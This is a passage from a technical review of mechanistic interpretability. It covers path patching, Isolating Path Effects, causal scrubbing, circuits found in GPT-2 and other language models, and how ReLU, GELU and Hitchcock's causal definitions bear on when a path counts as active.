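Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, score complete paths one at a time, using a method they call Isolating Path Effects. They begin with a change at the start of the path and work out how each component on the path alters it. If a component f normally receives the input u, and the change arriving along the path is d, then the component passes on

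f(u + d) − f(u)

Every other contribution to u keeps its clean value. For the long path in the example, the input changes by 3 − 1 = 2, so the output of f0 changes by f0(3) − f0(1) = 4. In the clean run, f1 receives 3, so its output changes by f1(3 + 4) − f1(3) = 3. Adding 3 to the clean output gives 6, the same answer as in the table, and the researcher doesn't have to build the copied graph.

The method can also remove a path's contribution without replacing it with a counterfactual. In the example, the change at the start is then −1, f0 passes on −2, and f1 passes on f1(1) − f1(3) = 0. The long path therefore has an effect of 0, compared with 3 when it carried the counterfactual. Both figures are correct because f1 is inactive on the reference input, so removing part of its input makes no difference, but a large enough increase activates it.

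Scoring one path takes little compute because only the components on that path have to run again, but the number of paths makes it hard to score them all. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can pass through one of 12 heads or skip them all, and then pass through the MLP or skip it. That gives 26 options per layer and 26^12, or about 95 quadrillion, paths through the model's 12 layers, even before counting token positions or separating queries, keys and values.

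Brunello and colleagues search backwards from the logits. They score a partial path, extend it towards the input if its effect exceeds a threshold, and otherwise drop it along with every longer path that contains it. They considered searching forwards, but an incomplete path that starts at the input can reach the logits in many ways, and scoring it exactly would require a full pass through the rest of the model. A gradient-based approximation needed less compute but worked badly in the early layers.

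The backward search assumes that a complete path never has a larger effect than the partial path it extends. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it can fail when effects cancel. If the two paths through f1 had equal and opposite effects, f1 would appear to contribute nothing, and the search would drop it without examining either path.

As the threshold falls, the number of paths and the computation required grow exponentially. With a threshold of 0.0001, the search on GPT-2 small found 97.5% of the components in Wang and colleagues' circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. These percentages don't count the components and edges that the search found outside that circuit. Brunello and colleagues say that the current version of the search is unsuitable for much larger models.

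A shared benchmark supports that judgement. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) compared circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of a network. It measured the faithfulness of each circuit, which is how closely the circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour when everything outside it takes counterfactual values. It then combined the results across sizes into a distance from the full model, where 0 is a perfect match. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, Isolating Path Effects scored 0.02, level with the best methods. On the same task in Qwen-2.5, a newer model with about half a billion parameters, it scored 0.57, while the best edge-based methods scored 0.01 and a random circuit scored 0.72. Brunello and colleagues think their search found too few edges in the deeper network.

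However, the benchmark accepts scores only for components or edges, so Brunello and colleagues had to give each edge the sum of the scores of all the paths that used it. Summing removes the distinction between paths that share an edge, which their method was designed to preserve, so the comparison does not quite test paths against edges.

### Testing what a component represents

Path patching tests where information travels, but not what it represents. The researcher changes what should be irrelevant and predicts that the output will stay the same. Interchange interventions use the same swap as activation patching, but the researcher also states what the component represents and uses that to predict the new output. For example, if a component records which name occurs twice, giving it a value from a sentence with a different repeated name should change the model's answer in a particular way.

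Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests claims about what activations represent by checking whether the model's behaviour stays the same when activations that supposedly mean the same thing are swapped. If a component only checks whether the first number in a list is greater than 3, its activation on a list that starts with 5 should be interchangeable with its activation on a list that starts with 8. Causal scrubbing makes every such swap that the hypothesis allows, working back from the output to the input, and gives random inputs to the parts that supposedly don't matter. Path patching is a special case in which the researcher makes no claims about meaning, so it needs only two inputs per test.

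Causal scrubbing can require combining many inputs in a single run. Redwood Research applied it to a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced, and testing their most detailed hypothesis took up to 51. That hypothesis recovered 72% of the model's performance, while two less detailed versions recovered 88% and 84%. A more detailed hypothesis allows more activations to be swapped, so it has more chances to fail. A high score doesn't establish what a component represents, because the method can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. One of its developers later wrote that its main contribution was negative results about interpretability, and that these led the team to abandon such work.

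### What a good score leaves open

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that their score measures whether a set of paths is sufficient, and that a sufficient set may be incomplete. They give the example of a behaviour that depends on a majority vote among identical voters. With five voters, any three that keep their reference values will preserve the output, whatever the other two do. The average unexplained effect is zero, although the network uses all five. Wang and colleagues' procedure would suggest that none of the five matters, because changing one voter at a time would never change the result.

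Something similar happens in less artificial cases, when many overlapping rules of thumb feed into a function that levels off at high values. A subset of them may be enough to push the function to its limit. The rest then add little to the score, so a researcher who prefers short explanations will leave them out.

The results also hold only for the distribution of inputs tested. A path may have no effect on those inputs because the network doesn't use it or because another path cancels it, and either can change on other text. Even within the tested distribution, a low average unexplained effect can hide a few inputs on which the explanation fails badly, and a small sample may miss them. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest looking at the largest unexplained effect when rare failures matter. Proving a hypothesis by path patching would require testing every possible input, which is infeasible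 for a large network.

The largest model in their own experiments was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Nguyen and colleagues have since worked with models as large as Qwen3-30B, which has about 30 billion, but they measured links between selected heads without freezing the components in between.

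## What have path interventions found in language models?

The standard example of a circuit found by path patching is still the one Wang and colleagues traced backwards through GPT-2 small for the Mary and John task.

### The Mary and John circuit

Wang and colleagues first patched the direct route from each head to the logits at the last word of the prompt. Only a few heads in the final layers had large effects. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference (9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, and both counts start at zero). These heads attend mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59. When the researchers applied the heads' weights to a name, that name was among the five highest-scoring words in over 95% of samples, compared with under 20% for an average head. They called these three heads name movers. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference, because these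 heads lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues suggest that this hedging protects the model from large losses when it is wrong.

The name movers' queries were the next receivers. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 strongly affected them. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Wang and colleagues called these four the S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence.

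These heads could tell the name movers to avoid the word "John" or to avoid the place where it first occurred. To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from sentences in which one or both signals pointed to the other name. The results roughly fitted

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and the name variable is 0 for an unrelated name. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name.

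The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", so the position of the first must reach them through their values. Patching those values revealed two duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first, and two induction heads, which attend to the word after the first. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and attend to whatever followed it. The keys of these induction heads depend on two other heads that attend to the previous word. Altering the position signal in the duplicate-token and induction heads reduced the logit difference at least 88% as much as altering it in the S-inhibition heads did. Altering only the name had less than 8% of that effect.

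With three weaker heads that affect the keys of the S-inhibition heads, and eight backup heads, the circuit has 26 heads:

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at each word which word came before it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Pass on the same position by attending to the word after the first "John" |
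| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the name movers are ablated |

When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, 87% of the logit difference remained. They also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit is complete, both should lose the same amount of performance. The two scores stayed close when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads. But a search for the worst case found sets that left a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the model's original logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit leaves out something the model can use. Faithfulness,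 meaning a close match to the full model's score, is weak evidence on its own that a circuit is right. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the 26-head circuit did, but removing random sets of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete.

If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they added another mention of "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

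*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) patched each head's output on 30 sentence pairs and recovered the main heads, which are the three name movers and head 10.7, in about seven minutes on an ordinary processor. It classes 10.7 as a backup head, whereas Wang and colleagues class it as a negative name mover, so patching located the head in both studies but did not settle its role.

### Induction in a two-layer model

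Induction heads are useful well beyond this task. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 expects "athan". Elhage and colleagues had explained this with two heads. A previous-token head labels each word with the word before it, and an induction head in a later layer finds the word whose label matches the current word and copies the labelled word. In 2023 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured how much of the behaviour this account covers in a two-layer, attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer. Their score was the proportion explained, calculated from the loss on each actual next word in ordinary web text, where 0% means that the account does no better than treating the two induction heads as irrelevant.

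Their first hypothesis was a literal version of the account. The induction heads' queries could use only the current word, their values only the word to be copied, and their keys only the output of the previous-token head. Every other path into the induction heads carried information from a different text. This hypothesis explained 28.2% of the effect.

Several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, so they pass on a transformed version of the word at that position. When the hypothesis included paths through these heads, its score rose to 48.6%. Tested separately, the part about values improved from 64.1% to 86.2%, and the part about queries improved from 48.7% to 72.6%. The induction heads therefore get much of their information about a word through other heads, as well as directly from its embedding.

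The part about keys barely improved. In this version the keys could use only the word immediately before the one to be copied, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suspected that earlier words mattered too. Letting the queries and keys use three recent words brought the total to 55.2%, which suggests that the model matches short phrases as well as single words.

To find what was still missing, they looked at the words on which the reduced model did worse than the original. Many were words such as "Newport" that had already appeared in the text. They proposed that head 1.5 also does something simpler than induction, which they call parroting: it raises the probability of earlier words that tend to recur, regardless of what came before them. To do this, the head's keys need to identify the word it might copy. Adding the paths that carry this information to the keys raised the score to 73.5%. The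 head's attention patterns support the idea, but more than a quarter of the effect remains unexplained even in this tiny model.

### Number ranges

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also built a circuit for their "The organization estimates that N-" prompts, which GPT-2 small tends to continue with a number somewhat larger than N. They swapped in a different number for one head at a time and kept the heads with the largest effects on the output probabilities. Two heads, 9.1 and 8.8, recovered 72.8% of the loss, and 8 of the 144 heads recovered 98.0%. The eight heads do not necessarily do the whole computation, because all the MLPs stayed intact.

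Path patching identified fewer heads than adding noise to the number, partly because noise also affects heads 5.6 and 6.1, which seem to detect only that a number is present. For head 6.1, the KL divergence in output was 0.017 with noise and 0.003 with a different number. The unfamiliar activations that noise produces may also disturb heads not involved in the task. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that they can't prove the shorter list is more accurate, because nobody knows the true mechanism.

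### The same heads in another task

Merullo and colleagues tested in 2023 whether different tasks share a circuit, since researchers would have to start again for each task if every one had its own. They chose a task that looks quite different from the Mary and John sentences. The model reads a description of three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and must name the colour of one. They used GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small does badly on this task. They first traced the Mary and John circuit in the larger model and found the same groups of heads. One notable difference is that its negative head, 19.1, attends only to the second mention of the giver and has the largest effect on the logit difference of any head.

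Path patching found stages in the colour task similar to those in the name task. Heads that detect repetition link the object in the question to its earlier mention, and mover heads copy a colour to the output. Between these stages, "content gatherer" heads pass the movers information about which object the question refers to, whereas the name task uses inhibition heads to signal what not to copy. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about the same as guessing among three colours. Doing the same to random heads had no effect. Of the 2% of heads with the largest effects in each task, 25 of 32 (78%) were the same, although Merullo and colleagues say they have no exact way to measure overlap.

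The inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but they spread their attention over all the colours, so they gave the mover heads no useful signal. Merullo and colleagues forced three of the inhibition heads and the negative head to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new mistakes, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit. This is stronger evidence of reuse than the overlap, because it shows that the heads interact in the same way in both tasks. The researchers had to know which colours were wrong, so the intervention isn't a practical repair.

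### Changing facts and chains of deduction

More recent studies have moved to tasks with several steps. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of objects in boxes, then instructions to put, remove or move objects, and asked what one box contained. They patched attention heads in CodeLlama-13B and Gemma-2-2B and traced four groups of heads. The earlier groups pass on where in the text an object appears, and the last group finds the object and raises its logit. The models used many of the same heads for objects from the opening list and objects added later in the two groups nearest the output, but mostly different heads in the two earlier groups.

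They could not find a circuit for removal. Patching is good at finding a signal that promotes an answer, whereas a removed object should be missing from the answer. They then used linear classifiers and found information about removal at two places in the instruction, the object's name and the box number. Erasing it at the box number had no effect, but erasing it at the object's name brought the object back into the answer. This suggested that the model marks an object as removed regardless of which box the instruction names.

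If so, the model should make mistakes that the original test could not reveal. Tang and colleagues told models to remove a hat from Box 0 when the hat was in Box 3. CodeLlama-13B then left the hat out of Box 3 in 84% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. When an instruction put a removed object back, CodeLlama-13B still left it out 62% of the time, but Llama-3.1-70B did so only 1% of the time. Erasing the mark corrected 66% of CodeLlama's errors with the hat and 24% with returned objects, so the mark explains the first kind of error better.

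*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) studied how a model tracks changing entities by patching paths into the values and queries of attention heads. A circuit of 38 of the model's 672 heads reached an accuracy of 0.89 when the other heads were mean-ablated, compared with 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 for random sets of 38 heads.

A component may not pass on the information that a classifier can read from it. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained small transformers to write a number N in base B and report the digit at position D, a calculation that involves the quotient N/B^D. The activations where the prompt gives D predicted this quotient very well (R² = 0.96), but the route from there to the output carried D, not the quotient. To show this, they replaced only the keys and values that the output positions read from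 that part of the prompt. Keys and values from a prompt with a different D changed the answer to match that prompt 99.84% of the time, but when only N or B differed, the answer never changed.

Nguyen and colleagues studied models that write out a chain of deductions. The models were least certain when choosing a premise, deciding whether to add another, and choosing a rule. For each decision, the researchers changed a fact or rule so that a different choice became correct, then patched attention-head outputs from the original run into the changed run just before the choice. Patching about 3% of the heads (30 of 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B) restored nearly all of the logit difference for choosing premises and rules, and 60–85% for deciding whether to add another premise. The heads that read the facts and rules are in earlier layers. Most of them had weaker effects, perhaps because several heads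 carry the same information.

As a check, they took about 3% of the heads, chosen from all three decisions, and set them to zero. On the researchers' own test problems, the models' reasoning accuracy fell almost to zero, while removing random heads did much less damage. On two existing reasoning tests, ProntoQA and ProofWriter, phi-4's accuracy dropped to 35.0% and 41.0%, respectively. Scores on a general-knowledge test also fell, though by less, so the heads are not used only for deduction. Setting heads to zero may itself account for some of the loss. The evidence is still stronger for these heads than for the links between them, because the researchers measured the links without freezing other components.

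### Idioms and links between clauses

An idiom means something that its words don't mean separately. Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, compared "That was a piece of cake" with near-copies such as "That was a slice of cake" in Gemma 2-2B. By layer 4, the model's representation of the idiom was much closer to that of "That was easy" (a cosine similarity of about 0.6) than the representations of the near-copies were (below 0.45). Gomes used this similarity as the metric because the figurative meaning might not show up in the next word. Gomes then replaced the value of one connection at a time with its value from a near-copy, and kept the connections whose replacement changed the similarity by more than a threshold.

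Across eight idioms, most exchange of information between words happened in layers 0 to 2, before the figurative meaning appeared in layers 3 to 5, and nearly all of it took place at the idiom's last word. One head, 2.0, mattered for six of the eight. Its queries and keys match strongly for "kicked" and "bucket" but only weakly for "kicked" and "sack", so it does not have a general signal for idioms. Gomes also found that early processing of an idiom changes the queries at its last word, so that later heads attend more to the idiom's other words. Gomes's checks are less thorough than those in the other studies. The thresholds were set partly by judgement. Gomes also pruned the final circuits for readability, so they may not reproduce the model's behaviour. The metric does not show whether these paths affect what the model writes.

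Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, studied how a model uses words such as "so" and "but". The model should complete "Bob is hungry, so" with "he goes to the canteen", and "Bob is hungry, but" with "the canteen is closed". They fine-tuned GPT-2 medium on this task until it chose the correct ending about 80% of the time. They then used gradients to approximate the effect of patching each edge, which is faster than patching them one by one. On average across 13 relations between clauses, about 200 edges recovered around 90% of the full model's logit difference.

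Random sets of 200 edges recovered almost nothing. But the Mary and John circuit, which Miao and Kan used as a second comparison, reached about 50%, and it matched or outperformed the new circuits on two relations. Some of the 90% therefore probably reflects a general ability to pick between options in the prompt. The new circuits also worked on texts that linguists had annotated under other theories of discourse, so they are less likely to depend on quirks of one dataset.

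### How far the newest studies go

Most of these experiments use matched pairs of prompts and measure a single word or choice. Even Nguyen and colleagues, whose models write long answers, supplied the correct text up to each decision and measured the next token. The models are mostly small, partly because finding circuits takes a lot of computation (*APP*, 2025). *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (September 2026) still used path patching on a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

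Some studies have examined longer outputs, usually with less precise interventions. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) replaced whole hidden states, which combine many paths, in Llama 3.1 8B and examined the text the model then wrote. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) found that patching one head at a time had no meaningful effect on whether a model moved towards step-by-step reasoning, and had to patch many heads together. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) used a more selective intervention on a model that handles images as well as text, changing one head's input at a given token while leaving other heads' inputs unchanged. It screened 1,152 heads on one set of examples and tested the chosen ones on another.

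*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studied models of up to 14 billion parameters that change their answer to a multiple-choice question when the prompt suggests an answer. It identified "reader" heads that attend to the suggestion and "writer" heads that affect the answer. Patching three early readers reversed 17 of 76 changed answers, while patching three random heads from nearby layers reversed 10. When the writers were frozen, patching the random heads reversed only 3. The writers evidently pass on signals from many heads, so the route through them is not specific to the readers.

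*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studied how a model's answer to one question influences its next answer, in models as large as 70 to 72 billion parameters. It patched attention heads rather than separate paths. In the smallest models, the ten most important heads accounted for 100% or more of the influence. Their share fell to 41–79% in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 28–40% in the largest. If other behaviours spread out in the same way, a circuit of a few dozen heads will explain less of a behaviour in a large model than it did in GPT-2 small.

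## When does a path count as active if activations are continuous?

Path patching gives each path a number, but researchers often also want a simpler answer about which paths the network used on a given input. They call those paths active, but the word has two meanings. In the philosophy of causation, a route is active if the effect depends on the cause through it. In the mathematics of neural networks, a path is active if every unit along it is on. A path can be active in only one of these senses, and in a transformer neither definition gives a clear yes or no.

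### Routes that make a difference

The philosophical definition comes from Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*. In one example, a trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if the trainee loses nerve. Let T be 1 if the trainee shoots, S be 1 if the supervisor shoots, and V be 1 if the victim dies:

S = 1 − T

V = 1 if T = 1 or S = 1, and 0 otherwise

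The trainee does shoot, so T = 1, S = 0 and V = 1. If the trainee had not shot, the supervisor would have, and the victim would still have died, so V does not depend on T overall. To test the direct route from T to V, Hitchcock holds S at its actual value of 0 and changes T to 0. V then becomes 0, so the route is active. In general, a route is active if the effect depends on the cause when every intermediate variable off the route is held at its actual value.

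Suppose Z is 1 only if X and Y are both 1, and Y is in fact 0. Changing X then makes no difference to Z, so the direct route from X to Z is inactive.

Noising a single path is almost the same as Hitchcock's test, with the clean run supplying the actual values. But Hitchcock counts a path as active if at least one other value of the cause would change the effect, and a patch tries only one. A path that scores zero with one corrupted prompt could therefore still be active by his definition.

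The definition is too easy to satisfy in a network with continuous activations, because almost any path will alter the output at least slightly for some change of input. For variables with many values, Hitchcock offers an optional amendment that requires "substantial" dependence. A path is then inactive if very few values of the cause make a difference to the effect, or if the effect barely changes. Hitchcock concedes that this is less precise but thinks it fits ordinary causal judgements better.

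### Paths with open gates

The other meaning comes from networks built with ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs 0 otherwise. We can write it as a gate multiplied by the input:

ReLU(q) = G(q) × q

where G(q) is 1 if q is positive and 0 if it is not. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, use this to break a network's output into separate paths. Take a network with two hidden layers and no constant terms. A unit j in the first hidden layer computes

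h(j) = G(j) × Σᵢ w(i→j) x(i)

where w(i→j) is the weight from input i to unit j. A unit k in the second hidden layer computes

h(k) = G(k) × Σⱼ w(j→k) h(j)

and the output y is the sum of w(k→y) h(k) over all k. Substituting each line into the next and multiplying out the brackets gives

y = Σᵢⱼₖ x(i) × [G(j) G(k)] × [w(i→j) w(j→k) w(k→y)]

Each term belongs to one path, which runs from an input through one unit in each layer to the output. The product of the gates on a path is 1 if they are all open and 0 otherwise, so the output is an exact sum over the active paths. Real networks usually add a constant, called a bias, to each unit's input. Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, show that each bias adds terms for paths that start at the biased unit, and closed gates remove these terms in the same way.

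The pattern of open and closed gates holds much of what a ReLU network learns. In *Disentangling Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units Using Duality*, Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021) trained an image classifier to 80.3% accuracy. They then kept its gates for each image and trained new weights from scratch, which reached 79.7% accuracy. When they used gates from an untrained network instead, accuracy was 67.1%.

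### Gates that never quite close

A network with two inputs and two hidden units shows what happens when the gates are not all-or-nothing:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = 3h1 + 5h2

At x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, the first unit outputs 1. The second receives −1, so it is off, and y = 3.

GPT-2 and many other transformers use GELU in place of ReLU. GELU multiplies its input q by the probability that a standard normal variable is below q. This probability acts as a gate that can take any value between 0 and 1. For an input of 1 the gate is 0.841, so the first unit outputs 0.841 and adds 2.52 to y. For an input of −1 the gate is 0.159, so the second unit, which ReLU would turn off, outputs −0.159 and adds −0.79.

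| Path | Input × weights | Contribution with ReLU | Contribution with GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 → h1 → y | 6 | 6 | 5.05 |
| x2 → h1 → y | −3 | −3 | −2.52 |
| x1 → h2 → y | −10 | 0 | −1.59 |
| x2 → h2 → y | 5 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Output | | 3 | 1.73 |

The sum over paths is still exact, but it now includes every path. A strongly negative input brings the gate close to zero, and at −3 GELU outputs only −0.004. But an MLP layer has thousands of units, and many small contributions can add up.

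Attention has a similar property. The softmax function raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so every position that a head can see gets a positive weight. If one position scores 5 points below another, it gets about 0.7% as much weight. Only the later positions, which the model masks out, get a weight of exactly zero.

Layer normalisation mixes the entries of the residual stream by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. For example, it turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into roughly (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58), so the zero entries become nonzero. If a head changes one entry, it usually changes all the normalised entries that later components read. Together, these three operations leave almost no path in a transformer with an effect of exactly zero.

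### A closed gate can open

Even with ReLU units, a path with a closed gate can still have an effect. In the example, h2 is off at x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, so removing the path x2 → h2 → y changes nothing. But if a researcher sends a counterfactual value of x2 = 4 along that path only, h2 receives 4 − 2 = 2, its gate opens, and y rises from 3 to 13, an effect of 10. By Hitchcock's test, the path was already active at the original input, because y depends on x2 even with h1 held at its actual value. The longest path in the earlier two-layer example behaved the same way.

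In Hitchcock's example of an inactive route, the variable Y works like a gate that lies off the route, so the test holds it closed. A ReLU gate responds to the same signal it lets through, so changing the signal can open it. Attention is closer to Hitchcock's example when information travels through a head's values, because the queries and keys set the attention weights, and a researcher can hold those weights fixed while changing the values.

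The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. A path can contribute to an output without explaining why that output differs from another. The path x1 → h1 → y has an open gate and contributes 6 to the output, but if x1 is 2 in both the clean and the corrupted input, patching this path doesn't change the output.

### Choosing a cut-off

In practice, researchers measure the size of each effect and keep those above a threshold. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that this turns continuous measurements back into a graph whose parts are either included or excluded, and that the cutoff is arbitrary.

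In the GELU example, the total depends heavily on the threshold. A threshold of 2 keeps only the two paths through h1, which add up to 2.52, or 0.79 more than the full output of 1.73. Lowering the threshold to 1 adds x1 → h2 → y and brings the total down to 0.94, which is 0.79 too low. The second graph has one more path but is no more accurate, because it still leaves out a path that partly cancels the one it added.

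If the behaviour is yes-or-no, the output needs a cut-off too. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, look for the input features that caused a prediction rather than for internal paths, but they face the same problem. In their example, a network gives a loan applicant a default risk of 0.66, and the bank treats anything from 0.5 upwards as high risk. If changing one feature would lower the score to 0.55, that feature alone did not cause the high-risk verdict under the bank's cut-off, but it would count as a cause if the cut-off were 0.6. Strobel and colleagues call the cut-off a modelling choice.

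### Choosing what "off" means

To measure what a path contributes, a researcher has to choose what to replace its activations with. In the GELU network, the second unit outputs −0.159. Setting it to zero raises y by 0.79. If the unit's average over some dataset were 0.4, setting it to that average would raise y by 2.79. Giving it the value it takes when x1 = 1 and x2 = 3 would raise y by 10.57. If y must change by at least 1 for the unit to matter, the unit matters under the second and third replacements but not when it is set to zero.

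Mueller considers zero ablation unprincipled unless zero is the unit's normal resting value. Mean ablation may replace activations with a value that never occurs. Mueller gives an example from Nanda in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, so their mean is the centre, which they never reach.

Resampling activations from a matched prompt misses the parts of a circuit that handle what the two prompts share. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model has to remember whether a variable in a Python program is a set or a string. Both programs in a matched pair use the same variable name, so patching between them can't detect the part of the circuit that copies the name, although the model needs it. Gao and colleagues chose mean ablation because it does detect that part. They acknowledge that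 it is a weaker test than replacing the supposedly irrelevant activations with values drawn from the whole training distribution. That stricter test was much harder to pass in early experiments.

The choice of ablation method can change a study's conclusion. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) compared circuits in image models before and after pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. Under mean ablation, pruning 90% of the weights increased the circuits' share of the model's nodes by 1.46 percentage points. Under resample ablation, the difference was 0.18 points, and its uncertainty range included zero.

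### Turning a patch up gradually

A researcher can also apply a patch in stages and watch the effect grow. In the small network, suppose the value of x2 sent along x2 → h2 → y rises from 1 to 4 while everything else stays the same:

| Share of the patch applied | x2 on this path | Effect with ReLU | Effect with GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One third | 2 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Two thirds | 3 | 5 | 5.00 |
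| All | 4 | 10 | 10.57 |

With ReLU, the path has no effect until a third of the patch is applied, and then its effect grows steadily. GELU has no such threshold. Measuring the effect of only the full patch would miss this difference, while testing only a third of the patch would show a clear effect with GELU and none with ReLU.

Gao and colleagues used graded patches to check whether a feature in a sparse model corresponds to something in an ordinary one. They trained a sparse model to match the computations of an existing ordinary model, along with maps between the two models' activations. One channel in the sparse model records whether a Python string opened with a single or a double quote. As they gradually shifted this channel from one value to the other, the ordinary model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. The rise was less steep in a second task,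 about whether a line of code should end in a colon, which they describe as partial editing of the model's representation.

An activation midway between two real ones may not correspond to any text, so an effect measured there may describe a state that the network never enters.

### Adding up local effects

A related idea is to split the effect at every point along the way and then add up the pieces. Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis*, developed it for continuous causes such as the number of cigarettes a person smokes. They wanted to avoid a paradox in the usual measures. Let X be the amount smoked, M blood pressure and Y the degree of heart disease, and ignore random variation:

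M = X

Y = X × M

The direct path can appear active or inactive depending on whether X rises or falls. When X rises from 0 to 1, Y also rises from 0 to 1. To measure the natural direct effect, we hold blood pressure at its old value of 0. Y then stays at 0, so the whole effect appears to run through blood pressure. When X falls from 1 back to 0, we hold blood pressure at its old value of 1. Y then falls by 1, so the whole effect appears to be direct.

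Kawakami and Tian move X in tiny steps and let M keep pace. At any level x, a small increase in X raises Y at a rate of x through the direct route, and also at a rate of x through blood pressure. Adding up each set of steps from 0 to 1 gives

∫₀¹ x dx = ½

for each route. The split is half and half in both directions, so the verdict no longer depends on which end counts as the reference.

The cumulative measure avoids the problem by measuring what each route carries on average during a gradual change, rather than what would happen if one route carried the full change alone. Two prompts also have no natural series of prompts between them, so a researcher has to draw a line between their embeddings or activations, and a different line could give a different split. Integrated gradients, which some circuit-finding programs use to estimate effects, also averages along such a line.

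### Active edges that do not make an active path

If A strongly affects B and B strongly affects the output, it does not follow that A affects the output through B. In the standard counterexample, which Hitchcock takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life. But the boulder didn't save the hiker's life, since without it the hiker would have been in no danger.

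Let F be 1 if the boulder falls, D be 1 if the hiker ducks, and S be 1 if the hiker survives. D equals F, and S is 1 unless the boulder falls and the hiker fails to duck. Survival does not depend on F overall, because the hiker ducks whenever the boulder falls. Neither route from F to S is active by Hitchcock's definition. The direct route is inactive because F makes no difference to S when D is held at 1. We can't test the route through D separately, because the direct route has no variable on it to hold fixed.

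Adding such a variable makes the route through the duck active. Let B be 1 if the boulder reaches a point one metre from the hiker's head, and 0 otherwise. If we hold B at 1 but remove the boulder's fall, the hiker sees nothing, does not duck and gets hit. Hitchcock rejects this model because using it means taking seriously a boulder that appears from nowhere.

Path patching makes this kind of change. It can send "no boulder" along the edge to the duck and "boulder" along the direct edge, in which case the hiker dies. So the route has a path-specific effect even though Hitchcock's preferred model counts it as inactive. This lets the researcher separate the routes, but it relies on a combination that would not normally occur.

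A chain can also fail to transmit an effect when no other route interferes. In another of Hitchcock's examples, a dog bites a bomber's right hand, so the bomber pushes the detonator with the left hand instead. The bite changes how the bomber pushes the detonator, and the explosion depends on the push but not on the bite. Something similar can happen in a network because a component's output is a vector. Suppose a head outputs two numbers, and an earlier component changes only the first while a later one reads only the second. Patching either edge alone shows an effect on the component at its end, but the earlier component has no effect on the later one through the head.

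Mueller argues that researchers should expect such failures by default. Suppose A affects B and B affects C. A is then guaranteed to affect C if A can produce every value of B and every route from A to C passes through B. Single neurons and heads are unlikely to meet these conditions, because many other components influence B and the number of routes around it grows exponentially with the number of layers between A and C. Every route does pass through the full residual stream at the end of an intermediate layer, but the full stream is too coarse to interpret. Because this argument is based on the architecture, we can't infer from it how often the failures occur in practice.

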